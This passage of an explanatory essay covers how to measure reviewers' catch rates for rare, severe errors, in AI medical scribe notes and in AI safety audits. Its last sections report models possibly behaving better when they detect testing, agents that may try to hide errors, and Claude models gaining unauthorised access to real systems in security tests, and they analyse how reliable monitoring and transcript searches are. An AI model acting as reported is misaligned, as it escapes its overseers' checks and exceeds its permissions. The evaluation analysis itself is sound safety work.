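The researchers would also vary the rates of severe and minor errors independently, with each kind appearing in either 2% or 20% of the notes. They would compare catch rates on the same errors in every condition, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers, and add other errors where a kind is meant to be common. Reviewers could learn how common each kind is from a practice session with feedback. The researchers would also tell half of the reviewers which notes were high-stakes, to test whether they check those notes more carefully. Every condition needs correct notes too, so that researchers can measure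 false alarms.

This would show what makes errors hard to catch, but not whether severe errors are harder to catch in ordinary work, where severity, appearance and rarity may go together. For that, auditors would also have to record the mix of errors in a random sample of real drafts. Suppose severity has no effect of its own, and the experiment finds these catch rates:

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
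| Looks ordinary | 40% | 25% |
| Looks odd | 85% | 70% |

If real minor errors are common and half of them look odd, reviewers will catch 62.5% of them. If real severe errors are rare and only a fifth look odd, reviewers will catch 34%. Severe errors would be much harder to catch in practice, even though severity itself doesn't affect whether reviewers catch an error.

The three views predict different results:

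| View | Appearance and frequency held equal | Natural mix of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors are harder to catch | Reviewers catch severe errors no more often than minor ones | Reviewers catch fewer severe errors in most tasks |
| Severe errors are easier to catch | Reviewers catch more severe errors, especially when they know the stakes | Reviewers catch more severe errors, even if these are rarer |
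| There is no general rule | The difference varies between tasks | Severe errors are harder to catch in some tasks and easier in others |

Testing rare errors takes a lot of reviewer time. As calculated earlier for a gap of 10 percentage points, researchers need about 63 errors of each severity, even with unlimited reviewers. Suppose they use 64 severe errors and want ten people to see each one. If severe errors appear in 2% of notes and each person reads 100 notes, the researchers need 320 reviewers. At two minutes a note, that is more than 1,000 hours of doctors' time. If severe errors appear in 20% of notes, they need only 32 reviewers, which makes it tempting to skip testing at the 2% rate.

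### The difficulty of planting natural errors

The experiment also needs errors that look like an AI system's own, and these can be hard to create. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact wasn't fully removed or the note no longer read naturally. When the researchers deliberately left a trace, 114 of 151 attempts passed. Removing a fact is difficult partly because about half of the critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong appeared in more than one place.

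A study that uses only clean deletions therefore tests an unusual kind of omission. It could also create a false link between severity and detection if omissions of severe facts that can be removed cleanly are easier or harder to catch than omissions of other severe facts.

Another method is to make the consultation difficult and collect the errors the scribe makes on its own. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations containing details that scribes tend to mishandle. At least one verified error appeared in 18.3% of the resulting notes, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations. The difficult details didn't make errors common, so researchers would need many such consultations to collect enough severe errors.

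Bowkis and colleagues propose cataloguing the errors that escape review in AI-written research. This would provide the data on severity that most studies lack, and would also show which review processes work better. But their main argument is about honest mistakes, and an agent that is trying to hide errors may make different ones.

They also suggest using research problems that people solved after the agent's training data ends, so the agent would make its own mistakes on problems with known answers. But published answers can also be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers it analyzed.

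### When nobody knows the right answer

People who assess whether a powerful AI system is safe have no answer key to check their results against. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. The model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. The tests had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested that they might have missed more.

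Tests that miss minor misbehaviour can still give some reassurance about severe misbehaviour if the severe kind is easier to detect, but the misses are a worse sign if it is harder to detect. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the safeguards and alignment training. They also weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk, which means, in the terms used for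 sampling, that they didn't know $d$.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer's access therefore affects what the review can detect, and evaluations should state how much the reviewer was allowed to see.

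Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts may be "harder to find and more harmful" than the company expects. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more non-public data than for its earlier review. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra data mattered.

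Evaluators can partly test a search by checking whether it finds known cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then the fourth in transcripts that the search had left out. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

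Finding four out of four is encouraging but weak evidence of a high catch rate. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and these four may be easier to find than others, since someone had already found them. Anthropic could learn more by adding staged incidents to the transcripts. If the search found all of 60 realistic staged incidents of a given severity, a catch rate below about 95% at that severity would be unlikely.
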